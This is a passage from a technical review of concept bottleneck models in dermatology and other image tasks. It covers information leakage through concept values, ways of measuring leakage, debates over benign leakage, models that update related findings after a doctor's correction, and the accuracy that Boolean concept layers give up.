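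Learned rules need a similar check because, as Stammer and colleagues warn, even a compact set of coherent concepts can reproduce a shortcut. Dermatologists have labelled DDI's images with the same SkinCon concepts, so researchers could apply the learned rules to those labels instead of the model's predictions. If the rules still missed most of the cancers, the concept predictor could not be the only problem. But DDI has only five images of telangiectasia, too few to settle whether a rule about telangiectasia is sound.

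## How information slips past the concepts

A label predictor can use any information in the concept values it receives, including information that the concepts' names don't cover. "Malignant, because of an ulcer" explains a diagnosis only if the value for "ulcer" carried only information about the ulcer. Soft concepts often carry other information too, and hard ones sometimes do.

### The second decimal

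Suppose two skin lesions both have an ulcer, but only one is malignant. A jointly trained model gives "ulcer" a probability of 0.73 for the malignant lesion and 0.71 for the benign one. A doctor would read both values as "ulcer: yes". A label predictor can tell them apart if it computes

$$\hat y=\sigma\big(500\,(\hat p-0.72)\big),$$

which is 0.993 for the first lesion and 0.007 for the second. The word "ulcer" fits both lesions equally well, so it can't be the reason for the different diagnoses. Something else about the image reached the label predictor through the second decimal.

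Joint training rewards this. If the benign lesion also had a probability of 0.73, its diagnosis loss would be 5.0. Lowering the probability to 0.71 cuts that loss to below 0.01 and raises the concept loss by only 0.03. The total loss therefore falls unless the concept loss has about 180 times the weight of the diagnosis loss. Concept accuracy doesn't change, because both probabilities are above 0.5.

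Sequential training can also leak information. A unit trained only on ulcer labels might return slightly higher probabilities for ulcers with a raised edge. If those ulcers are more often malignant, a label predictor trained on the unit's probabilities can learn to rely on the difference. Under independent training, the label predictor can't learn this because it trains on the true concept labels, which are only 0 or 1.

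### The first demonstrations

Two papers demonstrated leakage in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues compared the three training schemes and found that independent training came closest to what a concept model should do, while joint and sequential training tended to encode extra information about the image, according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026). Mahinpei and colleagues studied the form of the concept values and showed that a label predictor given probabilities or logits can exploit information about other concepts or the label itself, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026).

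Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, adapted one of Mahinpei's datasets for a larger study. Their simplest demonstration has two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is 1 if at least one of them is present. They trained three models and plotted what the unit for the first concept returned:

- In a hard model with independent training, the values clustered near 0 and 1, apart from some undecided cases near 0.5.
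- In a soft model whose concept loss had a weight of 1, the values also varied with the second concept and the label.
- With a weight of 0.01, the values followed the label more closely than the concept.

At a threshold of 0.5, the first two models had practically the same concept accuracy and F1, so these measures could not reveal the extra structure in the second model.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. The mutual information $I(a,y)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces that uncertainty. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

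$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The score compares how much a concept's predicted value reveals about the label with how much its true value reveals. If the predicted value reveals less, the unit has learned the concept badly, and the score is 0.

For example, take a rule that flags a lesion if it has an ulcer or visible blood vessels, and suppose that the four combinations are equally common. One unit leaks:

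| Ulcer | Vessels | Flag | "Ulcer" unit | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rule flags three lesions in four, so $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value for "ulcer" leaves no uncertainty if there is an ulcer and 1 bit if there isn't, for an average of 0.5 bits. The true value therefore provides 0.31 bits. The unit's value provides all 0.81, since 0.1 always means "don't flag" and the other two values always mean "flag". The score is

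$$\mathrm{CTL}_{\text{ulcer}}=\frac{0.81-0.31}{0.81}=0.62.$$

Yet the unit's concept accuracy is 100%. Rounding its values lowers the score to 0.

A second score measures interconcept leakage, which is how much more information the predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do. In this example, knowing whether a lesion has an ulcer doesn't help predict whether it has vessels, but the "ulcer" unit distinguishes lesions with and without vessels whenever there is no ulcer. If the "vessels" unit is exact, the score for this pair is 0.41.

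To check the scores, Parisini and colleagues gave trained models the true concept values and measured how far their accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on true values. Two soft models for artificial images of three-dimensional shapes had both classified every concept and label correctly. With the true values, one matched the reference predictor's accuracy. The other fell 67 percentage points short because its label predictor depended on information that the true values lacked, and it also had the higher leakage scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this shortfall in accuracy ranged from 0.49, on skin lesions, to 0.84.

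They also used the scores to look for causes. A low weight on the concept loss increased leakage, but raising the weight never eliminated it in soft models. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. On skin lesions with 18 concepts, a label predictor given the true concept values could reach 99.9% accuracy before the removal but only 84.0% after it, and leaked information could make up the difference.

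A label predictor that is too simple also increases leakage. For example, a linear layer can't represent a scar that affects the label differently when an ulcer is present, but joint training can compensate by raising the "ulcer" probability whenever both are present. In seven of nine comparisons, leakage increased when a linear layer had to learn a nonlinear task.

Parisini and colleagues describe how incomplete concepts could affect a cancer patient. A model recommends treatment from an image of a tumour biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the image contains any hint of spread, training may encode it in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

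### Forty parts and 158 classes

PartImageNet, one of the collections that Alshami and colleagues use in *CBM-Bench*, has an extremely incomplete set of concepts. It has 158 classes of animals and objects but only 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head", "quadruped tail" and "car side mirror". Two four-legged animals photographed from the same side usually have identical lists of concepts.

The researchers trained a label predictor on the true concept values to see how much these lists reveal. It classified about 12% of images correctly.

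| Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 100% | about 12% |
| Three hard models | 98% | 9–10% |
| Standard soft model | 99% | 71% |
| Minimal bottleneck (soft) | 98% | 72% |
| Concept embeddings (soft) | 98% | 75% |
| Ordinary network | none | 77% |

The soft models predicted the parts almost perfectly, but perfect predictions alone would give only about 12% accuracy. At least 59 percentage points of the models' accuracy came from information that the true part values don't contain. If such a model tells two breeds of dog apart and displays "head, body, foot, tail" for both, those concepts are correct but don't explain how it distinguished the breeds.

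Another test supports this for concept embeddings. Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts one by one, starting with those that mattered most to the answer. The embedding model's accuracy averaged 50% over the whole process, compared with 6% for the standard soft model. Each embedding apparently carried so much information about the class that losing the most important ones did limited damage.

The leakage score is a poor guide to the size of this effect. On PartImageNet, it was lowest when the concept loss had a weight of 1, yet the standard model reached 71% at that weight. Alshami and colleagues average the score over concepts, so it can be small even when the total leakage is large. If the 158 classes were equally common, identifying one would take 7.3 bits. Forty units that each leaked a separate 0.18 bits could supply all of that, and the average score would be only 0.025.

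Adding concepts until the list is complete can give information another way past them when the concept values come from a vision-language model. Wang and Paschke (2026) explain in *Concept Flow Models* that such a model describes an image by a vector of, say, 512 numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. With 512 sufficiently different phrases, a linear layer can recover everything in the vector, whatever the phrases mean. Earlier studies found that even random concepts kept accuracy high as their number approached the length of the vector. A classifier might recognise cats partly by their scores for "body paint" or "doors". De Santis and colleagues found a similar effect with phrases such as "bird pizza". Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and allow each branching point only a few concepts, which limits how much of the vector any one decision can recover.

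### Codes made of zeros and ones

Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 removes the information in their decimals, but the rounded values can still carry information beyond the concepts they name. Gao and colleagues tested a plain hard model on blood cells. It identified 98.2% of the cells correctly, although only 64.5% of its concept values were right, or about 15 of the 24 attributes for a typical cell.

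The arithmetic makes this possible. Three binary units have eight patterns, which is more than enough for five cell types. The following code is made up, but a linear layer could read it without error:

| Cell type | "Round nucleus" | "Pink granules" | "Vacuoles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophil | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eosinophil | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Basophil | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lymphocyte | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Monocyte | 1 | 0 | 0 |

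The label predictor would receive only Boolean values with medical names, and anyone could inspect its weights. A doctor would read that a cell is a lymphocyte because it has pink granules and vacuoles but no round nucleus. Lymphocytes typically have a round nucleus, so the explanation would be false even though it accurately describes the last step of the computation.

Gao and colleagues don't discuss the gap between the two figures. They say hard models generally perform poorly because they predict each concept separately and ignore correlations, but the standard soft model also predicts concepts separately, and it got far more concepts right. More likely, the classification loss outweighed the concept labels. That is only a guess, since Gao and colleagues don't fully explain how they trained the baseline, and their own rule-based model also passes on binary values and got 95.3% right.

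The same baseline also predicted concepts badly on skin lesions. Its concept accuracy was 86.4%, slightly below what a model would score by answering "absent" every time, but it still classified lesions as benign or malignant with 73.5% accuracy.

Alshami and colleagues found the opposite. Their three hard models had almost no leakage on any of three image datasets, and concept accuracies of 96% to 98%. The difference is probably due to training. They trained one model in stages, so that errors in the final answer never affected the concept units. They trained the other two jointly, but drew each concept value at random according to its probability. Random draws make the second decimal of that probability nearly useless to the label predictor. If "ulcer" has a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.71, the label predictor receives a 1 on average two more times per hundred draws, and its average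 answer can change by at most 0.02.

Parisini and colleagues write that hard models can't leak by definition, but they call a model hard only if it uses binary values and is trained independently. Results from Galliamov and colleagues suggest that each of these properties helps prevent leakage. On birds, joint training raised the accuracy of a soft model from 63.9% to 70.8% compared with independent training, but raised that of a binary model only from 64.4% to 65.0%. On a collection of animals, the gains were closer, at 2.4 points for the soft model and 1.7 for the binary one.

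The near-zero scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A binary unit can carry at most 1 bit, so with 158 equally common classes its score cannot exceed 0.14. With five cell types the limit is 0.43. Each score also covers only one concept, so it can miss a code spread over several units. Suppose one unit returns 0 or 1 at random, and a second returns the same value for malignant lesions and the opposite value for benign ones. Neither unit alone carries information about the diagnosis, so both score 0, but together they determine it.

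On PartImageNet, the hard models classified no more images correctly than the predictor given the true concept values, so they can't have gained much from hidden codes. This test doesn't work for birds, because the true attributes are enough to identify every species.

*CBM-Bench* also measures purity, which is meant to show whether each true concept corresponds to exactly one unit. It starts from the information that a concept and a unit don't share,

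$$\mathrm{VI}=H(c\mid\hat c)+H(\hat c\mid c),$$

and converts it into an agreement of $1/(1+\mathrm{VI})$. Purity is the gap between a concept's best and second-best matching units, averaged over concepts. An exact "ulcer" unit in the earlier example has an agreement of 1, the "vessels" unit has 0.33, and the gap is 0.67. With the leaky unit the gap shrinks to 0.33.

Hard models had higher purity on all three collections. But the formula penalises any variation in a unit's values, harmful or not. If the "ulcer" unit returned 0.1 or 0.3 at random, it would leak nothing, but its purity would still be 0.33. Hard models may therefore score higher partly because their units take only two values.

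Neither score measures grounding. For example, a unit that recognises blue jays and returns "blue crown" doesn't leak, because the true crown label reveals just as much about the species.

Galliamov and colleagues try to reduce leakage without making the concepts binary. Their training objective rewards concepts for information about the label and penalises them for information about the image:

$$I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;C),$$

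where $X$ is the image, $Z$ is the network's internal description of it, $C$ is the concept layer, $Y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They report less leakage, and on birds the accuracy of the jointly trained soft model rose by nearly two percentage points. The penalty discourages units from storing irrelevant detail, such as the background. It is less clear that it discourages a code for the label, since such a code needs few bits and the second term rewards it.

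### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. In practice, he says, a list of concepts is almost never complete, because annotators can't foresee every property that a diagnosis will need and labelling more of them is expensive. A model without leakage must then be inaccurate, as the hard models were on PartImageNet, and studies have found that people put accuracy ahead of interpretability.

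He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a residual part $R_i$ that it leaves alone, and let $R$ stand for all the residual parts together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

which means that the residual parts hold everything in the image that bears on the label and that the true concepts leave out. The second, localisation, requires that what concept $i$ adds to the prediction of the label is in $\bar C_i$ and nowhere else. In the biopsy example, the value for grade would have to be separate from any estimate of whether the cancer had spread.

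To train for sufficiency, he adds a loss that measures errors in the label after the program has replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The label predictor then has $C$ and $R$ to work with, and the lowest loss it can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow anyway, because networks tend to find simple solutions, and using a true value in place is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

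His main experiment uses 22 of the 112 bird attributes. The non-leaky model is independently trained and has only those concepts. The leaky model adds 500 units without labels or names, and its label predictor is a linear layer over all 522. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the non-leaky one 47.6%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

Espinosa Zarlenga sorts the objections to leakage into three kinds, and his evidence does not answer them equally well.

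**Corrections become unreliable.** Replacing a value that has a hidden second meaning may do damage. With 22 concepts, several leaky models did not become more accurate when they received true values. With the new loss they did, including the model with 500 extra units. Leakage therefore doesn't always make a model impossible to correct, though this result doesn't show that every leaky model can be corrected. On an animal task with only 9 of 85 concepts, some models lost accuracy at first as corrections arrived, because each correction overwrote leaked information.

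A good response to corrections is also weak evidence of how a model reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the new loss to an ordinary network, using 22 of its neurons as stand-ins for concepts. The network became correctable even though he never penalised those neurons for disagreeing with the concept labels. In concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector for a concept's true state ("present" or "absent") revealed more about the label than the vector for the other state. Selecting the right vector could therefore improve the answer partly by bringing in leaked information.

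**Explanations become incomplete.** To test this, he compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two linear layers. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.01. The 4.31 overlap is impressive because the leaky model had 522 units, yet its largest weights were still on nearly the same named concepts.

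However, a ranking of the largest weights leaves out the combined effect of the small ones. Five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a score, while 500 units with weights of 0.1 can add 50 if they are all at 1. The accuracy figures show that the unnamed units mattered. The leaky model must have been right on at least a quarter of the images the non-leaky model got wrong, and the 22 named concepts don't explain that advantage.

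Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This reply confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the bird's true species. A hard model with 22 concepts can't account for the true species, but its concept values completely determine its own answer, right or wrong. When two species have the same concept values, a reader can see that the model had no basis for choosing between them. The leaky model is right more often, but a reader can't tell when its answer is based on the named concepts.

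**Shortcuts become harder to detect.** A shortcut can pass through the unnamed units, and corrections may fail when images come from a new source. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these concerns legitimate but doesn't try to rebut them, arguing that all neural networks learn shortcuts. That is true, but doctors want named findings partly to expose shortcuts. If a chest X-ray model had 500 unnamed units, a chest drain could raise the score for a collapsed lung without changing any finding on the screen. In a hard model without unnamed units, the drain could raise the score only by switching on a named finding, which a radiologist could check against the image.

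For high-risk uses, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept model if true concept values can't predict the label well and no further annotations are available. Espinosa Zarlenga would instead use the leaky model and accept a partial explanation. For a birdwatcher, 26 points of accuracy are probably worth more than a complete explanation. A doctor would at least need to know how partial the explanation is. With a linear label predictor, the screen could show this by adding up the contributions from named findings and unnamed units separately. If a lesion's malignancy score is 2.4, with 0.6 from the named findings and 1.8 from the unnamed units, then the ulcer listed among the findings is not the main reason for the diagnosis.

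## How findings inform one another and how a doctor can correct them

When a doctor overwrites a wrong finding, the label predictor recomputes the diagnosis from the edited list. In most concept bottleneck models, the other findings stay the same, even if they usually accompany the corrected one. Three newer designs update the other findings too, so a single correction can fix several errors.

### The first experiments

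Koh and colleagues tested corrections on knee X-rays and bird photos in 2020. A program called an oracle, rather than a doctor or birdwatcher, replaced the model's prediction for a concept with its true value from the dataset.

For knees, the model predicted an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The researchers always corrected the ten findings in the same order, which they had worked out on separate images. Correcting the first two cut the typical error (root mean square error) from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

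The benefit of correcting findings depended on how Koh and colleagues had trained the model. With all ten findings corrected, independent training gave the lowest error, because the label predictor had learned from true values. A jointly trained model with a weight of only 0.01 on the concept loss became slightly less accurate when it received true values, because its units no longer matched their names well. A label predictor with three layers also gained more from corrections than a linear one, although both had been about equally accurate before. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

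Corrections were harder to make on the bird data because the label predictor received logits, and no logit means exactly "present". The researchers set a corrected attribute's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, since a person who sees a red wing can answer every question about wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. The program chose the groups at random, so many were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

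### Why one correction should change other findings

A standard model treats findings as independent once it has seen the image. If $S$ is the set of findings that the doctor has checked, then for any other finding $j$

$$P(c_j=1\mid x, c_S)=P(c_j=1\mid x).$$

Suppose a photograph of a mole is slightly blurred, and the model gives an atypical pigment network a probability of 0.48 and streaks 0.34. A dermatologist examines the mole and confirms the pigment network. If moles that look like this one tend to have both findings or neither, streaks are now more likely, but the standard model leaves their probability at 0.34. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler, where a user's confirmation that the bird is mainly yellow should also make a yellow crown more likely. If the model doesn't update related concepts in this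 way, a user may have to correct each one separately, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out.

Treating concepts as independent can also cause errors before anyone corrects the model. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) mentions fur and scales, which exclude each other. If a model gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to an animal having both.

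### Predicting findings in sequence

Havasi and colleagues' remedy is to predict the concepts one at a time and let each prediction depend on the earlier ones:

$$P(c\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(c_k\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}).$$

For the blurred mole, the model might first predict a pigment network with a probability of 0.48. It gives streaks a probability of 0.55 if the pigment network is present and 0.146 if it is absent, for an overall probability of 0.34. When the dermatologist confirms the pigment network, the model raises the probability of streaks to 0.55.

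Correcting a later finding is harder to use for updating earlier ones. If the doctor confirms streaks instead, the model has already predicted the network without that information, so it draws many samples and weights each by the probability it gave to her answer. Of 100 samples, about 48 have a network and get a weight of 0.55 each, or 26.4 in total. The other 52 get 0.146 each, or 7.6 in total. The probability of a network rises to 26.4/34, or 0.78.

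The sequential model predicted all 112 attributes correctly for 81.4% of bird images, compared with 68.0% for a plain hard model. It identified the species correctly in 81.7% of images, compared with 79.5%. Its two figures are almost the same, as one would expect if it had memorised each species' list of attributes, so its gain is weak evidence of better grounding.

Havasi and colleagues also used hospital records to predict an early warning score, which adds points for signs such as severe low blood pressure or mild fever. The model predicted all 22 signs correctly for 41.0% of records, up from 38.7%, but each pass through the training data took 173 seconds instead of 27. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that on birds, the sequential model took about 15 times as long as a standard one to make predictions.

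### Scores that rise and fall together

Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid the sequence by treating the logits as random quantities with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For each image, their model predicts an average logit $\mu_j$ for every finding and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the logits vary together. If a correction sets the network's logit to $\eta'_n$, the average logit for streaks becomes

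$$\bar\mu_s=\mu_s+\frac{\Sigma_{sn}}{\Sigma_{nn}}\,(\eta'_n-\mu_n).$$

But a doctor answers "present", so the model must convert that answer into a logit, $\eta'_n$. If the network's logit is already above the 95th percentile that Koh and colleagues use, the doctor's confirmation would lower it and make streaks less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the most extreme value in the direction of the doctor's answer within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction. For one finding, that value is 2.58 standard deviations from the average.

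For example, a mole might have average logits of 0 for a pigment network and −0.7 for streaks, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If a doctor confirms the pigment network, its logit is set to 2.58 and the average for streaks rises to $-0.7+0.8\times2.58=1.36$, which corresponds to an increase in probability from 0.33 to 0.80.

Park objects that the model updates from this chosen number instead of from the answer itself. In this example, weighting every possible logit by how well it explains the answer "present" gives an average logit of only 0.41. The logit for streaks then rises to −0.37, a probability of about 0.41, so the shortcut greatly overstates what the doctor's answer implies.

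Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that their model gained more from the first few corrections than standard and sequential models did. Before any corrections, it identified 69.9% of birds, compared with 69.2% for the sequential model and 67.7% for a plain model with hard (yes-or-no) concepts. The covariance matrix in their model grows with the square of the number of concepts, so the model becomes very large with hundreds of concepts. For the 22 common SkinCon findings, the matrix has only 253 distinct entries, so size would hardly matter.

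### Weighing typical combinations

Park's own model, published in November 2026, explains the links between findings by a small number of typical combinations, called profiles or latent classes. The model learns these profiles without labels, and they are not diagnoses. For each image, it gives profile $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, and within that profile it gives finding $j$ a probability $p_{kj}$. Findings are independent within a profile but not overall, because knowing one finding changes how likely each profile is, and therefore how likely the other findings are.

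The update follows from Bayes' rule. Within profile $k$, the probability of the doctor's answers is

$$L_k=\prod_{j\in S}p_{kj}^{\,c_j}(1-p_{kj})^{1-c_j}.$$

The probability that the image has profile $k$ and that the doctor gives these answers is therefore $\pi_kL_k$. Dividing by the total over all profiles gives the new weights:

$$\pi'_k=\frac{\pi_kL_k}{\sum_l\pi_lL_l}.$$

Because findings are independent within a profile, the answers leave the other values of $p_{kj}$ unchanged. The new probability of any unchecked finding is the reweighted average

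$$P(c_j=1\mid x,c_S)=\sum_k\pi'_k\,p_{kj}.$$

Two profiles reproduce the figures for the blurred mole:

| Profile | Weight before | Network | Weight × network | Weight after | Streaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Before the correction, the probability of streaks is $0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.1=0.34$. When the dermatologist confirms the pigment network, profile A becomes three times as likely as profile B, and the probability of streaks rises to $0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.1=0.55$. If the dermatologist then rules out streaks, the two profiles become equally likely, since $0.75\times0.3$ and $0.25\times0.9$ are both 0.225.

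The update can change the diagnosis. If neither profile includes a blue-white veil, the two-of-three rule requires both the network and streaks. Once the dermatologist confirms the network, the probability of melanoma under this rule is 0.55. A model that treats the findings as independent would give 0.34 and, with a threshold of 0.5, would classify the mole as not melanoma.

However, 45% of such moles have a network and no streaks. For those moles, a doctor's correct answer about one finding makes the model more likely to be wrong about another. The screen should therefore show which findings the doctor entered and which the model revised in response.

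### Results on birds

Park compared the models on the 112 bird attributes, with an oracle that answered questions about the most uncertain attributes first. The last column gives accuracy averaged over every number of corrections from 0 to 112.

| Model | No corrections | Five corrections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hard | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Gaussian | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Profiles | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

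A soft model identified 67.5% of birds without corrections, so the profiles more than made up for the information lost by making concepts binary. The averages are all high because every model is nearly perfect once it has most of the attributes. The column for five corrections is more relevant to a busy user.

Birds are an unusually favourable test because the shared species lists link the attributes much more closely than separate labels for each bird would. One profile, for example, groups blackbirds with a crow and a cowbird, all uniformly black. On the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, the average was 84.5% with profiles, 83.0% with the Gaussian and 81.9% with the plain model.

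Much of that smaller lead came from a difference in training. In the main comparison, Park trained the new model's label predictor partly on true concept values but did not do this for the other models. The lead over the Gaussian shrank from 1.5 points to 0.5 when all three had this extra training, and the Gaussian was slightly ahead, at 83.0% to 82.7%, when none had it. Park reports this check only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much the extra training contributed on birds.

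The Gaussian model also became less accurate on CIFAR-10 after the first few corrections, while the model with profiles improved steadily. Park attributes this to the large jumps in the logits of uncertain concepts.

### Which finding to ask about first

A doctor may have time to check only a few findings, so the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested several ways to choose in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. On bird images, it took 43 corrections in random order to halve the number of misclassified images, but 12 when they started with the attributes whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. The difference was smaller when the oracle corrected whole groups of attributes at once, with 11 groups needed in random order and 7 when the most uncertain came first.

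A finding can be uncertain without mattering to the diagnosis. Suppose a dermatologist has confirmed an atypical network and a blue-white veil. The lesion already scores 4 on the seven-point checklist, so it is suspicious whatever else she finds. If irregular blotches have a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty rule would still select them as the next finding for her to check.

Another rule calculates how much an answer would be expected to change the diagnosis:

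$$s_j=(1-\hat p_j)\,D(\hat y_{j=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat p_j\,D(\hat y_{j=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the current prediction, $\hat y_{j=0}$ and $\hat y_{j=1}$ are the predictions after each possible answer, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions. For the blotches, $s_j$ is 0. The rule runs the label predictor about twice for every finding, but the computation usually costs far less than a doctor's time. It worked best on the skin photographs labelled with SkinCon concepts, though Shin and colleagues found a smaller advantage over random order there than on birds.

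No order of corrections was best in every test. Park tested a similar rule, which picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer most. After five corrections on birds, the Gaussian model reached 84.4% with this rule and 87.9% when uncertain attributes came first. On CIFAR-10, the rule did better, reaching 78.7% compared with 71.4%.

The uncertainty rule handles confident mistakes poorly. If the model mistakes hairs on a mole for streaks and gives streaks a probability of 0.98, the rule will put streaks almost last in the order of questions for the doctor. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the largest errors first, which worked exceptionally well but requires knowing the true values in advance. A doctor who reads the whole list of concepts might notice a confident mistake without being asked.

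### When the doctor is wrong

If a model is right about a finding 95% of the time and a doctor 80%, letting the doctor overwrite the model's predictions makes the finding less reliable. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with pictures of fictional robots. The researchers set a rule that determined each robot's type from seven body parts. They compared a perfect oracle, a simulated expert who was right about each part 80% of the time, and a language model that looked at the pictures. The table shows how often a standard concept model identified the type correctly with each of them.

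| Who makes the corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most when answering only one question. Further answers increasingly replaced predictions that had been right.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but it did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, which was where the concept predictor most needed correction. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A doctor's average accuracy may therefore matter less than their accuracy on the findings the concept predictor gets wrong.

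A doctor cannot correct a finding that is missing from the list. In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues listed only the foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had other shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

A model can also treat an answer as evidence that may be wrong. If a doctor errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that they say "present" under profile $k$ is

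$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{kj}+\varepsilon\,(1-p_{kj}).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the probability that the dermatologist reports a network becomes 0.74 under profile A and 0.32 under B. Her "yes" raises the probability of streaks from 0.34 to 0.46, instead of 0.55. Later answers that fit profile B better can outweigh this one.

Park tested this on birds by reversing 10% or 20% of the oracle's answers. The figures are again averages over every number of corrections.

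| Model | 10% wrong, trusted | 10% wrong, allowed for | 20% wrong, trusted | 20% wrong, allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hard | 92.9% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Gaussian | 94.2% | 91.1% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Profiles | 95.9% | 97.4% | 82.3% | 93.7% |

When 20% of the answers were wrong and all the models treated every answer as correct, the profiles gave no advantage. They helped a great deal when the model accounted for errors, but the test was easier than real use because the model was given the exact error rate and the errors were independent. A dermatologist who mistakes hairs for streaks may do so on every hairy mole and misjudge related findings for the same reason.

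Errors in the training labels make mistaken corrections more harmful. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy when a few corrections were wrong. Models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy from even slight errors in the corrections, and accurate corrections alone could not repair the damage from the noisy labels.

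### Answers from the dataset

Nearly all of these experiments simulate the expert with the dataset's own labels, which may make corrections look more useful than they are. For birds, the simulated expert answers from a list of traits for the species, whereas a birdwatcher would describe the individual bird. Five yes-or-no answers from such lists can separate up to 32 species, so together with the photograph they are often enough to identify the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their bird results were optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species never differ. For CIFAR-10, the "true" concept values come from CLIP, so the simulated expert is another network.

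The knee X-rays are closer to medical practice, since most of the corrections came from one radiologist's readings. Koh and colleagues took their results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said showing this would require careful studies with people. The radiologists' findings are used directly to determine the arthritis grade, so the corrections gave the model part of the evidence behind the grade it had to predict.

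The clinician studies described earlier tested explanations rather than corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left uncertainty about the user's answers to future work, and Park names medical imaging as a next step for the model with profiles. A trial in medical imaging would need doctors to answer from the image without seeing the dataset's labels, and it would have to count both the errors they fix and the correct findings they overturn.

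## What the constraint costs in accuracy

A model often has to answer before a doctor has corrected any of its findings. A Boolean concept layer can make that first answer less accurate than an ordinary network's. Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it can't supply findings that are missing from the model's list of concepts.

### Patients with the same findings

If a concept layer passes on one pattern of 0s and 1s, the label predictor must give the same answer for every image with that pattern. $K$ concepts allow $2^K$ patterns, so the model can tell apart at most $2^K$ kinds of case. The real number is usually far smaller, because many patterns never occur and different diseases can share one. Take 100 patients with four skin diseases, simplified so that each disease always looks the same:

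| Disease | Patients | Raised plaque | Scale | Ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discoid eczema | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vitiligo | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three findings allow eight patterns, but only three occur, and psoriasis and eczema share one of them. The best rule answers "psoriasis" for the shared pattern and is wrong about all 30 patients with eczema. In general, the highest possible accuracy is

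$$\sum_{c\in\{0,1\}^K} P(c)\,\max_y P(y\mid c),$$

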